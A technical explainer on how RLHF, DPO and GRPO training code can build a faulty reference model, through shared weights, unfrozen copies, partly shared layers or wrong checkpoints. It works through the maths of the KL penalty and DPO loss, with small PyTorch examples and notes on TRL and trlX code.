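# Reference-model construction errors in RLHF frameworks: shared weights, unfrozen copies and adapter tricks

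## What the reference policy does and what keeps it fixed

Developers first pretrain a large language model on a large body of text, which teaches it to continue documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example exchanges then teaches it to answer questions, and a further stage moves its answers towards those that people prefer. In the classic form of this stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human judgements of responses, fit a reward model to those judgements, and then optimise the language model by sampling responses and rating them with the reward model (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

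This optimisation involves two language models. The policy, written π_θ, is the model being trained. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each situation a probability distribution over actions; here the situation is a prompt and the action is a response. The reference policy, or reference, written π_ref, is a second model that the code compares with the policy at every step. It is usually the SFT model, which is also the policy's starting point, as *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) notes.

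RLHF compares the policy with a reference because the reward model is only a rough guide. Its scores are most reliable on text similar to its training data, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a penalty on distance from the reference as keeping the policy near such text. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) lists the problems the penalty should reduce: language drift, over-optimisation of the reward, and loss of the model's earlier abilities.

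All of this assumes that the reference keeps the weights the experimenter chose. Training code can build a reference that shares weights with the policy, changes during training or starts from the wrong checkpoint, and the run can still finish without an error message.

### One training step

In reinforcement learning, a step begins with a prompt x, from which the policy generates a response y. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, the code reads y from a dataset instead. In both cases, the code then runs the prompt and response through the policy, which yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position, and keeps the log-probability of the token that actually comes next. It then runs the same tokens through the reference without tracking gradients, because the reference should not be trained. Lambert's *Regularization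 in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* shows this in a few lines of Python that score the tokens under both models, select the log-probabilities of the generated tokens, and subtract one set from the other.

The result of the subtraction is the log-ratio:

d = log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of the token log-ratios. A positive d means the policy gives the response a higher probability than the reference does.

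Suppose the policy gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.90, and the reference gives them 0.40, 0.25 and 0.90. The token log-ratios are 0.223, −0.223 and 0, so their sum, d, is 0 for the whole response. The models assign different probabilities to two of the three tokens, but d is the same as it would be for two identical models.

### The objective and its optimum

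The usual objective for the reinforcement learning stage is to choose the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

with responses y sampled from π. Here r is the reward, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β is a positive number that sets how much reward one unit of divergence costs. The divergence is the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the policy, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the same form also covers training in which a program checks answers for correctness; only the source of r differs.

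The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Lambert derives it in reverse. Write out the divergence between π and π*, substitute log π* = log π_ref + r/β − log Z, and collect terms:

KL(π ‖ π*) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − E[r]/β + log Z = −J(π)/β + log Z

Z does not depend on π, so maximising J is the same as minimising π's divergence from π*, and that divergence is smallest when π equals π*.

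The reference therefore helps determine the optimal policy, as well as restraining the policy during training. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A with reward 0 and B with reward 1, and β is 1. The optimal policy gives B a probability of 0.23 if the reference gives it 0.1, and 0.73 if the reference gives it 0.5. Using the wrong reference thus changes the policy that training aims for, even with the same reward and β. The size of the effect depends on β. When β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives B a probability above 0.999 under either reference.

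Most recipes fix β at a small value. Lambert recounts that the first work to apply RLHF to language models instead used a controller that raised β during the run when the measured divergence exceeded a target and lowered it when the divergence fell short. With such a controller, the log-ratio also determines the strength of the next penalty.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

Nobody can sum over every possible response, so training code estimates the divergence from the tokens it has. The estimates k1 and k3 are the common ones:

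k1 = d

k3 = exp(−d) − 1 + d

k1 follows directly from the definition. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* describes the weakness of such simple estimates: they have high variance and can come out negative, although the true divergence cannot. k3 adds the term exp(−d) − 1, whose average is zero over tokens that the policy sampled, provided the policy gives some probability to every token that the reference can produce. The average of k3 is then the same as that of k1, while each single value is zero or more and reaches zero only at d = 0. For the three tokens above, k1 adds up to 0, and k3 adds up to 0.023 + 0.027 + 0 = 0.05.

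According to the documentation for PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, which computes k3, the estimate is unbiased only on tokens drawn from the sampling distribution. On other tokens, the result is still a non-negative measure of difference, but it no longer estimates the KL divergence. (The function takes the log-ratio with the opposite sign, so its formula is exp(d) − 1 − d.)

### A KL term in the reward and a KL term in the loss

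The code can put the estimate in either of two places, and the placement determines how an error in the reference affects the policy.

The first is the reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the objective is equivalent to maximising a modified reward, r − β·d. The code computes d as a plain number, subtracts β·d from the score, and uses the result to weight the gradient of log π_θ(y|x). This arrangement is documented in *RLOO Trainer*, a page in the manual for TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for this kind of training. RLOO is a method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. PPO, the older standard algorithm for RLHF, also subtracts the penalty from the reward.

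The alternative is to add the estimate to the loss and let automatic differentiation work through it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which also scores each sampled response against others for the same prompt, does this with k3, as Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* sets out. The gradient for one token is then

∇k3 = (1 − exp(−d)) · ∇log π_θ

so the reference acts through the factor in brackets, which is zero at d = 0 and grows as the policy raises a token above its reference probability. If the code puts k1 in the loss, the gradient is ∇log π_θ alone. The reference has dropped out, and the average of what remains is zero over the policy's own samples.

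Shah and colleagues tested all four combinations on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using competition mathematics problems and β between 0.05 and 1. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss. With k1 in the loss, several runs became unstable, and with k3 in the reward, runs collapsed partly or completely at every β. Of the two stable combinations, k1 in the reward gave better final models, and it is the only one of the four with an unbiased gradient. A penalty that seems to have no effect, or a run that collapses, can therefore result from the placement of the KL term even when the reference is correct.

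### The DPO loss

DPO reaches the same optimum without a reward model or any sampling. Solving the formula for π* for the reward gives r = β·log(π*/π_ref) + β·log Z(x). For two responses to the same prompt the Z terms cancel, so the difference in reward is β times the difference in log-ratios. Putting the trained policy in place of π* and fitting the human choices as a logistic function of that difference gives the loss for one pair, in the form that Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documents:

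L = −log σ(β · (d⁺ − d⁻))

σ is the logistic function, and d⁺ and d⁻ are the log-ratios of the preferred and the rejected response. While the policy still equals the reference, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If d⁺ later becomes −1 and d⁻ becomes −6, with β at the library's default of 0.1, the loss falls to 0.474, even though the policy now gives both responses less probability than the reference does. Hugging Face describes this as typical and says that training widens the gap mostly by lowering the rejected response's probability.

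The gradient shows where the reference enters:

∇L = −β · σ(−β · (d⁺ − d⁻)) · (∇log π_θ(y⁺) − ∇log π_θ(y⁻))

The last bracket contains only the policy. The reference affects only the weight in front, which starts at β/2 and shrinks as the gap between the log-ratios grows. A wrong reference therefore changes the size of the update for a single pair but not its direction. Over a whole dataset, these errors in size change the direction of the total update.

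### Five conditions for a fixed reference

The algebra treats π_ref as a fixed function from tokens to log-probabilities. For the code to match it, five conditions must hold.

1. The reference has its own storage. In Python, giving a model a second name copies no numbers. Both names then lead to the same tensors, the arrays in memory that hold the weights, and an update to one changes the other.
2. Nothing updates it. A genuine copy can still move if the optimiser holds its parameters, or if some routine writes the policy's weights into it (some trainers offer this on purpose, as an option).
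3. Its forward pass is deterministic: the same tokens give the same log-probabilities each time. The usual threat is dropout, a training technique that sets a random fraction of a network's internal values to zero and scales up the rest. It is active in training mode and inactive in evaluation mode. With dropout on, two passes of one model over one input disagree, and d is no longer zero even between identical weights.
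4. It starts from the intended reference, the checkpoint that the experimenter means to use. If the user supplies no reference, Hugging Face's DPO trainer takes the policy's state before training begins, which is right whenever the policy starts from that checkpoint.
5. It reads the same inputs as the policy. Conversations reach a model through a chat template, a rule that turns a list of messages into one sequence of tokens with markers for who is speaking. If the two models read different sequences, d mixes the difference between the models with the difference between the inputs.

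Each of these can fail without raising an exception. The loss function receives two arrays of log-probabilities, which don't record the weights or tokens they were computed from. If the shapes match, the subtraction works, and k3 and the DPO loss accept any finite log-ratio. Even a log-ratio of exactly zero can be correct, since a correctly built reference that starts from the same weights as the policy should give zero on the first step.

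A missing reference model is an error only if the experimenter intended to use one. Some recipes deliberately set β to 0, and Hugging Face's RLOO trainer then loads no reference model.

### Five ways to build one

The simplest construction meets the conditions at a price in memory. A model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, and a separate reference takes another 14 GB for a network that never learns anything. Much of the variety in reference code comes from attempts to save that second 14 GB. Five constructions are common:

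- An in-memory copy duplicates the policy's weights before the first update and freezes the duplicate.
- A second load from disk reads a checkpoint again, as a separate model.
- A partly shared network keeps one set of lower layers for both models and duplicates only the layers above them, an option that Hugging Face's *Models* offers as a way to save memory.
- An adapter-off reference uses the policy's own network, with its trainable adapter switched off for the reference pass.
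- Log-probabilities computed in advance replace the reference with a table of stored numbers, one set for each response in the dataset.

The adapter in the fourth construction is usually a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and adds to it the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A. The optimiser trains only B and A. In the standard set-up B starts at zero, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the base model, and switching the adapter off later should restore the base model. However, the base model may not be the intended reference, because some experimenters begin preference training with an adapter that already holds the results of SFT.

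Stored log-probabilities suit DPO, where the responses are known before training starts. Reinforcement learning produces new responses at each step, so it needs a reference model that the code can run. Stored log-probabilities cannot drift, but if the pass that computed them used the wrong checkpoint or a different chat template, the error enters every later step that uses them.

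## References that share weights with the trained policy

When the reference shares its tensors with the policy, every optimiser step changes both models. With dropout off, the two forward passes return the same probabilities throughout the run, so the log-ratio d is 0 for every token. A correct reference also gives d = 0 on the first step, so a run with this fault looks normal at the start.

### How sharing arises in PyTorch

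The simplest way to share weights is to give one model a second name. In the PyTorch forum thread *Create a copy of a model along with loaded weights*, a user wrote `modelCopy = model` and asked whether this made a second model with the same weights. The answer was that `modelCopy` refers to the original model, so parameter changes show up under both names. The same mistake occurs when a preference-training script loads one model and passes it to the trainer as both policy and reference.

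Calling `state_dict()` on a PyTorch model returns a new dictionary that lists every parameter by name, but its entries still point at the model's live tensors. People use this dictionary to save checkpoints. PyTorch's manual warns that if someone keeps the state dictionary of the best model so far, later training steps will continue to update it, and it will end up holding the final, overfitted weights. In *Saving array of state_dicts*, a fast.ai forum thread, a user stored a state dictionary every 20 steps and found after training that all of them matched the last one. `copy.deepcopy` fixed the problem, and a reply in *How can I save best model state_dict during training?* recommends the same call.

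The following lines compare the three on a model with a single weight:

```python
policy = torch.nn.Linear(1, 1, bias=False)
torch.nn.init.ones_(policy.weight)              # the weight is 1.0

alias = policy                                  # same model, second name
snapshot = policy.state_dict()                  # new dictionary, same tensor
separate = copy.deepcopy(policy)                # new model, new tensor

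optimiser = torch.optim.SGD(policy.parameters(), lr=0.1)
policy(torch.tensor([[2.0]])).sum().backward()  # the gradient is 2.0
optimiser.step()                                # 1.0 - 0.1 * 2.0 = 0.8

alias.weight                                    # 0.8
snapshot["weight"]                              # 0.8
separate.weight                                 # 1.0
```

PyTorch's optimisers update weights in place, so a reference model that shares memory with the policy changes as the policy trains. A deep copy avoids this because it has its own memory.

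A live snapshot can still give a sound reference, depending on how and when the script loads it. By default, `load_state_dict()` copies values into the receiving model's existing tensors. The reference is therefore sound if the script loads the snapshot into a second model before the first update, but if it loads the snapshot after 500 updates, the reference is the policy at step 500. With `assign=True`, PyTorch instead puts the snapshot's tensors themselves into the receiving model, and the two models share storage from then on.

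### What remains of a KL penalty

Training code normally runs the reference without tracking gradients, so its log-probabilities are detached: automatic differentiation treats them as constants, even if they came from the policy's own weights. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) put the two placements of the KL term, in the reward and in the loss, into one framework. Either way, the penalty's gradient for a single token is β times some coefficient times ∇log π_θ, and the coefficients are easy to compare:

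| Estimate and placement | Coefficient on ∇log π_θ | Value at d = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | d | 0 |
| k3 in the reward | exp(−d) − 1 + d | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | 1 − exp(−d) | 0 |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 1 |

GRPO puts k3 in the loss. At d = 0, both the estimate and its gradient factor are 0, so the penalty adds nothing to the loss or the update, whatever the value of β, and the policy trains on reward alone.

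With k1 in the reward, the modified reward r − β·d equals r because d is 0. In the previous section's example of a prompt with two responses, β was 1 and the reference gave the better response a probability of 0.1. The optimal probability of that response was 0.23 with the penalty, and it is 1 without it. A controller that adjusts β to hold the divergence at a target makes no difference, because β is multiplied by 0. The controller measures a divergence of 0, which is below any target, and keeps lowering β.

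When the k1 KL estimator is used in the loss, even a correct reference has no effect on the gradient, so sharing weights changes the logged KL but not the updates.

The KL gradient can also be wrong when the reference is correct. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) argues that differentiating through a KL estimate does not in general give the intended gradient, and that common implementations also ignore the effect of earlier tokens on later ones. It names TRL and Open Instruct, another open-source training codebase, among the projects these problems might affect. Correcting the estimator would not help a run with shared weights, because the full gradient of the divergence is the average of d·∇log π_θ(y|x) over whole responses, and d is 0 for every response.

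The rule that d stays at zero has one exception, which occurs in some trainers that score a batch under the reference once and then make several updates on it. With shared weights, the stored scores come from the policy at the start of the batch. The log-ratio is 0 at the first update and usually slightly off zero at later ones, so k3 in the loss weakly pulls the policy back towards that starting point. The next batch resets the starting point to the updated policy.

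A healthy GRPO run can look much like a run without a KL penalty. In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user posted logs in which the loss was repeatedly logged as 0.0. Another forum member multiplied the final KL, about 0.00055, by the β of 0.04 and got 0.000022, almost exactly the final training loss in the logs. With one update per batch, the normalised advantages (each response's reward relative to the others in its group) sum to zero, so the reward part of the loss is near zero and the KL term supplies nearly all of the loss. The reward part still has a gradient, and the logged gradient norm stayed between about 0.06 and 0.12. If this run had shared its weights, the loss would still have been logged as 0.0 and the gradient norm would still have been above zero, but the logged KL would have stayed at zero instead of rising from about 0.0004 to 0.0006.

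### What remains of the DPO loss

In DPO, a shared reference separates the value of the loss from its gradient. Both log-ratios stay at 0, so the loss for each pair stays at its starting value of ln 2, about 0.693. A loss that never changes looks like a model that never learns, but the gradient is not zero:

∇L = −(β/2) · (∇log π_θ(y⁺) − ∇log π_θ(y⁻))

Each update raises the preferred response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. Because the policy and reference share weights, their log-probabilities change by the same amount, and the differences passed to the loss function are zero again at the next step.

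The weight in front of the gradient is β·σ(−m), where m = β·(d⁺ − d⁻) is the scaled margin. With a correct reference the weight shrinks as m grows, but with a shared one the code computes m = 0 however far the policy has gone. For β = 0.1:

| Scaled margin against the intended reference | Loss, correct reference | Weight, correct reference | Loss, shared reference | Weight, shared reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
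| 0 | 0.693 | 0.0500 | 0.693 | 0.0500 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.0269 | 0.693 | 0.0500 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.0119 | 0.693 | 0.0500 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.0018 | 0.693 | 0.0500 |

A shared reference keeps weighting every pair equally instead of shifting weight towards the pairs that the policy still gets wrong, as a correct reference would. At a margin of 4, this gives the pair about 28 times the weight it should have.

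When the reference shares weights with the policy, the updates are those of gradient descent on −(β/2)·(log π_θ(y⁺) − log π_θ(y⁻)). This has no lower bound, because the rejected response's log-probability can fall forever, so training has no stopping point. Suppose three in four annotators prefer y⁺, and the dataset contains the pair with both labels in that proportion. The correct loss balances the two labels at σ(m) = 0.75, which is m = 1.10, or a gap of 11 between the log-ratios at β = 0.1. With shared weights, the net weight in favour of y⁺ is 0.05 · (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.025 at every step, so training continues to favour y⁺ past that point.

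β also loses its meaning. It should set how far the policy may move from the reference, but here it only multiplies the gradient by a constant. According to Hugging Face's *Training customization*, TRL's DPO trainer uses the AdamW optimiser by default, and AdamW divides its steps by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a constant factor largely cancels. As long as gradient clipping does not intervene, runs with β = 0.01 and β = 0.5 should come out nearly the same.

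An example custom trainer on the same page replaces the logistic loss with a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m). With a correct reference, a pair stops contributing once m exceeds 1, but with a shared reference, the loss stays at exactly 1 and the gradient keeps its full weight of β (0.1 here) throughout training.

All of these results assume a detached reference, and the example on that page detaches it by running the reference under `torch.no_grad()`. If the code leaves this out and the reference is the policy itself, gradients flow through both terms of the log-ratio and cancel:

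∇d = ∇log π_θ(y|x) − ∇log π_θ(y|x) = 0

If the reference shares weights with the policy and its forward pass runs without `torch.no_grad()`, the DPO loss stays at 0.693 and its gradient is zero, so the policy learns nothing (weight decay, if the optimiser uses it, still shrinks the weights). With a separate, frozen reference, omitting `torch.no_grad()` does not affect the updates. GRPO does not stall this way because the reward part of its loss does not depend on the reference.

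### The identity check in TRL

In 2024, TRL added a guard against the simplest form of this error. The release notes for TRL 0.11.0 list pull request 2057, by RylanSchaeffer, which makes the RLOO, PPOv2 and OnlineDPO trainers raise an error unless the policy and the reference "have different identities". PPOv2 was a rewritten PPO trainer that TRL was introducing to replace the old one, and OnlineDPO applies the DPO loss to pairs that the policy generates during training. The notes describe the change in one line and mention no failed run, so they suggest that the contributor thought the mistake likely enough to block but don't show how often anyone made it.

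In Python, `policy is ref_policy` tests whether both names refer to the same object. This catches a script that passes one model twice, but two different model objects can still share all their weights. A shallow copy, `copy.copy(policy)`, returns a new outer object that contains the original layers. Loading the policy's state dictionary into a second model with `assign=True` produces two complete models that share one set of tensors.

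TRL's value-head wrapper can also lead the policy and reference to share weights. PPO needs a value head, a small extra output that predicts future reward, and TRL supplies a wrapper class that adds one to a language model. In Hugging Face's source, the class loads fresh weights when given a model's name but keeps the existing object when given a model already in memory. If someone loads a model once and wraps it twice, as policy and as reference, the two wrappers are separate objects that contain the same language model. Comparing the tensors' memory addresses would reveal the sharing, which an identity check on the wrappers would miss.

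Freezing the reference exposes some of these cases. PyTorch stores whether a parameter is trainable in the parameter object's `requires_grad` flag. With a shallow copy, both models hold the same parameter objects, so freezing the reference also freezes the policy, and a full fine-tuning run stops with an error at the first backward pass. With two value-head wrappers, freezing the shared language model produces no error because the policy's value head can still train, but the language model never changes. After `assign=True`, the models have different parameter objects that share the same memory, so freezing the reference leaves the policy trainable and training continues with d = 0.

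### Sharing only the lower layers

Some frameworks deliberately share weights between the policy and the reference. A transformer language model turns tokens into vectors with an embedding table, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the result into token probabilities with an output head. If training changes only the upper layers, the lower ones are the same in both models, so the framework needs to store and run them only once.

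*trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023) presents a training library that uses this idea under the name Hydra. The policy, the reference and the value network share a single frozen trunk of lower layers. The reference also has its own frozen copies of the upper layers and the output head, according to the library's manual (trlX, *RL Models*). The code therefore runs the tokens through the trunk once, then passes the result through the trainable upper layers to get the policy's probabilities and through the frozen copies to get the reference's. For a model with 7 billion parameters spread evenly over 32 layers, a reference branch of 8 layers takes 3.5 GB, compared with 14 GB for a full second model.

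Freezing layers limits what the policy can learn. Havrilla and colleagues measured how much by training models of 125 million to 20 billion parameters on a task that rewards positive sentiment, with different shares of the layers frozen. About half the layers could stay frozen before the best attainable reward fell, and for larger models this cut memory use by nearly 50%. Freezing all but two layers hurt the larger models more than the smaller ones. On harder tasks, freezing layers also lowered the KL divergence from the base model, in some cases enough to make the KL penalty unnecessary. Because the shared layers were in fact frozen, the lower divergence means that the policy stayed closer to its starting point.

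A trainable shared trunk gives a low figure for a different reason. Let w be the trunk's weights and u the upper layers' weights, with starting values w₀ and u₀. The policy uses (u, w), and the reference should use (u₀, w₀). Because the two share one trunk, the reference branch uses (u₀, w) instead, which matches the intended reference only while w = w₀. Running the reference branch under `torch.no_grad()` does not protect w, because the policy's gradient still reaches it. The trunk has to be frozen for the policy as well.

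A model with one weight in each part is enough to show the size of the error. Let the probability of the first of two possible tokens be σ(u·w), with both weights starting at 1:

| u | w | Policy | Intended reference | Reference with shared trunk | True KL | Measured KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.858 | 0.731 | 0.818 | 0.047 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.731 | 0.818 | 0.021 | 0 |
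| 1.5 | 0.667 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.661 | 0 | 0.011 |

The second row is the typical case. The trunk and the upper layers have moved the policy in the same direction, but the trunk's contribution appears in both sets of probabilities and cancels, so the measured KL is about an eighth of the true one. The upper layers still contribute because they have changed in the policy but not in the reference. In the third row only the trunk has moved, so the penalty is zero. The error can also go the other way. In the last row, changes in the two parts offset each other, and the code penalises a policy whose probabilities have not changed.

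In trlX, the `num_layers_unfrozen` setting controls how many layers are frozen, and some values leave no trunk for the policy and reference to share. According to CarperAI's *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, the project's front page, 0 freezes all transformer layers. The default is −1 in the manual's entry for the Hydra model. In trlX's code for ILQL, an offline training method, a positive number freezes all but that many top layers, and −1 freezes none. If −1 has the same effect in PPO, the policy needs a complete separate reference at the default setting.

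The ILQL code also freezes layers by looping over the transformer layers, so it doesn't freeze the embedding table. In a Hydra model, the table feeds both branches, so a loop like this would need an extra line to freeze it. If the model uses the same matrix as its embedding table and output head, training the policy's head would also change the input to the reference.

With a LoRA adapter, the policy and the reference can share the whole base network. CarperAI's *Collapse reference+learner hydra heads when using LoRa* (2023), a feature request for trlX, proposes keeping one frozen set of upper layers for both models and adding the adapter's weights only for the policy. The reference is then the policy with its adapter turned off.

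### Whether TRL's shared layers save memory

TRL's `create_reference_model` function has an option to save memory by sharing lower layers. In one published copy of Hugging Face's source, the option does not reduce the reference's memory use. The function first deep-copies the entire policy. It then goes through the parameters in order, treats those before the first unshared layer as shared, and freezes them in the policy. With the usual ordering, these include the embedding table. For each shared parameter, the function fetches the matching reference parameter as `ref_param` and runs `ref_param = param`.

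This last line is meant to make the reference model share the policy's tensor, but assignment only changes what a name refers to, so the local name `ref_param` now refers to the policy's parameter while the reference model still holds its own copy. The same rule is why `ref = policy` shares weights by accident. Writing `ref_param.data = param.data` would have made the reference use the policy's memory and allowed PyTorch to free the duplicate.

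The reference's lower layers are still correct. They hold the starting values, and the policy's lower layers can't move away from those values because the function has frozen them. But the reference takes up as much memory as a full copy, which is 14 GB for the model with 7 billion parameters, no matter how many layers the user asks to share. Freezing the policy's lower layers does save some memory, because an optimiser such as AdamW stores two extra numbers for every parameter it trains and none for the frozen ones.

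In TRL's source, `create_reference_model` returns a full, frozen deep copy when the call gives no number of shared layers. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* for the older PPO trainer could give the impression that sharing was normal, because it described the reference created when users supplied none as one "with shared layers".

The function raises an error under DeepSpeed ZeRO-3, which splits each weight tensor across several processes to save memory. No single process holds the complete weights, so a deep copy made in one of them would be incomplete. According to the error message, the user should load the reference separately from a checkpoint.

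## Separate copies that start from the wrong weights or move

A reference model with its own tensors does not automatically change with the policy, but training can still update it, and it can start from the wrong checkpoint.

### Four safeguards

Scripts commonly use four settings to keep a reference model fixed. Setting `requires_grad=False` on its parameters stops automatic differentiation from storing gradients for them. Running its forward pass inside `torch.no_grad()` excludes the output from the backward pass. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torch.autograd.grad_mode*, results computed in that mode have `requires_grad=False` even when the inputs have `requires_grad=True`. Leaving the reference out of the optimiser prevents optimiser steps from changing it. Calling `eval()` turns off dropout but has no effect on gradients. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* covers evaluation mode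 alongside the actual ways of disabling gradients because people often confuse them.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `requires_grad=False` | Gradients for the reference's weights | Direct writes to the weights, dropout |
| `torch.no_grad()` | Gradients from passes run inside the block | Passes run outside it, direct writes, dropout |
| Absence from the optimiser | Optimiser steps | Gradients that pile up in memory, direct writes, dropout |
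| `eval()` | Dropout | Gradients, optimiser steps, direct writes |

Any of the first three, applied from the start, stops gradient descent from training a fully separate reference. Their effects differ when the reference and policy share layers. In a Hydra model whose shared trunk is trainable by mistake, gradients can still pass through the reference's frozen upper layers into the trunk, but `torch.no_grad()` stops them. None of the four prevents a routine from copying or averaging the policy's weights into the reference.

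A reference can end up in the optimiser through an ordinary wrapper class:

```python
class Pair(torch.nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, policy):
        super().__init__()
        self.policy = policy
        self.ref = copy.deepcopy(policy)

pair = Pair(policy)
optimiser = torch.optim.AdamW(pair.parameters())   # includes pair.ref
```

PyTorch registers any model assigned as an attribute of another model, so `pair.parameters()` returns both sets of weights. The deep copy also inherits `requires_grad=True` from the policy. Only a no-gradient block around the reference pass keeps the reference fixed here. Without that block, adding `pair.ref.eval()` would not help.

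### A trainable reference in DPO

Let φ be the reference's weights, and write G for the gap between a model's log-probabilities for the two responses:

G_θ = log π_θ(y⁺|x) − log π_θ(y⁻|x)

G_φ is the same gap for the reference. The scaled margin in the DPO loss is m = β·(G_θ − G_φ), and the two gradients are

∇_θ L = −β · σ(−m) · ∇G_θ

∇_φ L = +β · σ(−m) · ∇G_φ

Gradient descent therefore raises the policy's gap and lowers the reference's, so the policy learns to favour the preferred response while the reference learns to favour the rejected one. If both start from the same weights, their first steps are equal and opposite, so for a small step the reported margin grows twice as fast as the policy's own gap. AdamW's first steps are also equal and opposite because it scales both gradients in the same way.

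The error over a longer run is easy to calculate for a model with a single weight w, where G = w. The rows below compare a correct run with a faulty one after the same number of very small gradient steps. The policy's true margin is its scaled margin against the intended reference.

| Margin, correct run | Reported margin, trainable reference | Policy's true margin, trainable reference | Loss, correct run | Loss, trainable reference |
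|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.644 | 0.600 |
| 1.00 | 1.58 | 0.79 | 0.313 | 0.187 |
| 2.00 | 2.71 | 1.36 | 0.127 | 0.064 |
| 4.00 | 4.71 | 2.36 | 0.018 | 0.009 |

The faulty run shows a lower loss and a larger margin, but its policy has learned less. Half of the reported margin comes from the reference getting worse, but the whole margin reduces the weight σ(−m). With the earlier dataset, where three in four annotators prefer y⁺, the loss still balances at a gap of 11 between the log-ratios, but in this model the policy accounts for only 5.5 of that. In a real network, the two sets of gradients diverge once the weights differ, so the factor of two holds only at the beginning.

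Shared weights hold the loss at its starting value, but a trainable reference model makes it fall faster than it should. An experimenter could easily mistake this for the effect of a good learning rate.

### A trainable reference with a KL penalty

When the code adds k3 to the loss, the reference's gradient for one token is

∇_φ k3 = −(1 − exp(−d)) · ∇log π_φ

Gradient descent raises the reference's probability for that token when d is positive and lowers it when d is negative. Averaged over the policy's samples, these updates amount to fine-tuning the reference on the policy's own responses. The penalty still pulls the policy back towards the reference, but it also moves the reference towards the policy.

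In the earlier prompt with two responses, β is 1 and the intended reference gives B, the better response, a probability of 0.1. With k3 in the loss, plain rewards and a fixed reference, the policy settles at a probability of 0.32 for B. The exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective is 0.23, and the difference comes from k3's biased gradient. If the reference can train too, it stops changing only when it matches the policy. The penalty then has no gradient, so the reward keeps raising the probability of B towards 1, as it would with no penalty.

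The logged KL does little to reveal the error. In a calculation with very small steps and equal learning rates for both models, the KL divergence between policy and reference stays below 0.04 and eventually falls back towards zero, while the policy's divergence from the intended reference climbs towards 2.3. With a fixed reference, the logged KL settles at 0.18, so the faulty run looks better controlled.

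Under plain gradient descent, a small β slows the reference model's movement because the model's whole gradient is proportional to β. AdamW largely removes this protection because it normalizes the gradient's scale, which cancels the constant factor β. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.04 therefore barely slows the reference model.

When the k1 penalty is in the reward, it is a constant during backpropagation, so the reference receives no gradient. PyTorch's optimisers skip a parameter whose gradient is `None`, but they take a step when the gradient is a tensor of zeros. `zero_grad()` sets gradients to `None` by default, so the reference's weights don't change even if the optimiser holds them.

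AdamW can change the reference's weights even when their gradient is zero, because it still applies weight decay. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a decay of 0.1, each step shrinks a weight by one part in a million, or about 1% over 10,000 steps. This happens only if the reference received a gradient earlier and the code then overwrote it with zeros (`set_to_none=False`) instead of setting it to `None`, which is an unusual combination. AdamW's momentum would also move the reference a little further in its old direction.

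### A reload that ignores changes in memory

A perfectly frozen reference can still hold the wrong weights. Hui-design (2025), in *R1-Video-fixbug*, published a GRPO trainer adapted from Hugging Face's code for models that read images and video. The purpose was to repair a different fault, in which the reference never received the video, but the file also shows how trainers of that period chose the reference's weights. Leaving out its special cases for particular models, the constructor works roughly like this:

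```python
if using_zero3:
    reference = load_by_name(model_id)    # a fresh load
elif not adding_adapter:
    reference = frozen_copy(policy)       # a copy in memory
else:
    reference = None                      # no second model
```

In an ordinary run of full fine-tuning, the second branch copies the model as it stands in memory. Under DeepSpeed ZeRO-3, the first branch loads a model from disk or from Hugging Face's online store. If the user passed a model object, `model_id` comes from `model.config._name_or_path`, the name under which that object was originally loaded. (The last branch relies on switching an adapter off. Because the ZeRO-3 test comes first, a ZeRO-3 run with an adapter loads a full second model anyway.)

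The branches produce the same reference only if the model still has the weights that its stored name points to. For example, a script might load a base model, merge the results of SFT into it, and pass the merged model to the trainer. The reference is the SFT model on one GPU, but it becomes the base model when the same script runs on a cluster with ZeRO-3, because the stored name still points to the base model. Loading an SFT state dictionary into the model object has the same effect. Loading a specific revision can also cause a mismatch, since the name alone leads to the default revision.

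If SFT raises the probability of B from 0.1 to 0.5 in the two-response example, the target probability at β = 1 is 0.73 in the single-GPU run and 0.23 in the cluster run. The cluster run would also log a KL of about 0.51 at its first step, where the single-GPU run logs 0. A DPO trainer with the same branch would count the change made by SFT as progress made in DPO training, so its loss would not start at 0.693. If SFT had widened the gap for a pair by 5, the loss at β = 0.1 would start at 0.474, and the pair's weight in the gradient would start at 0.038 instead of 0.050.

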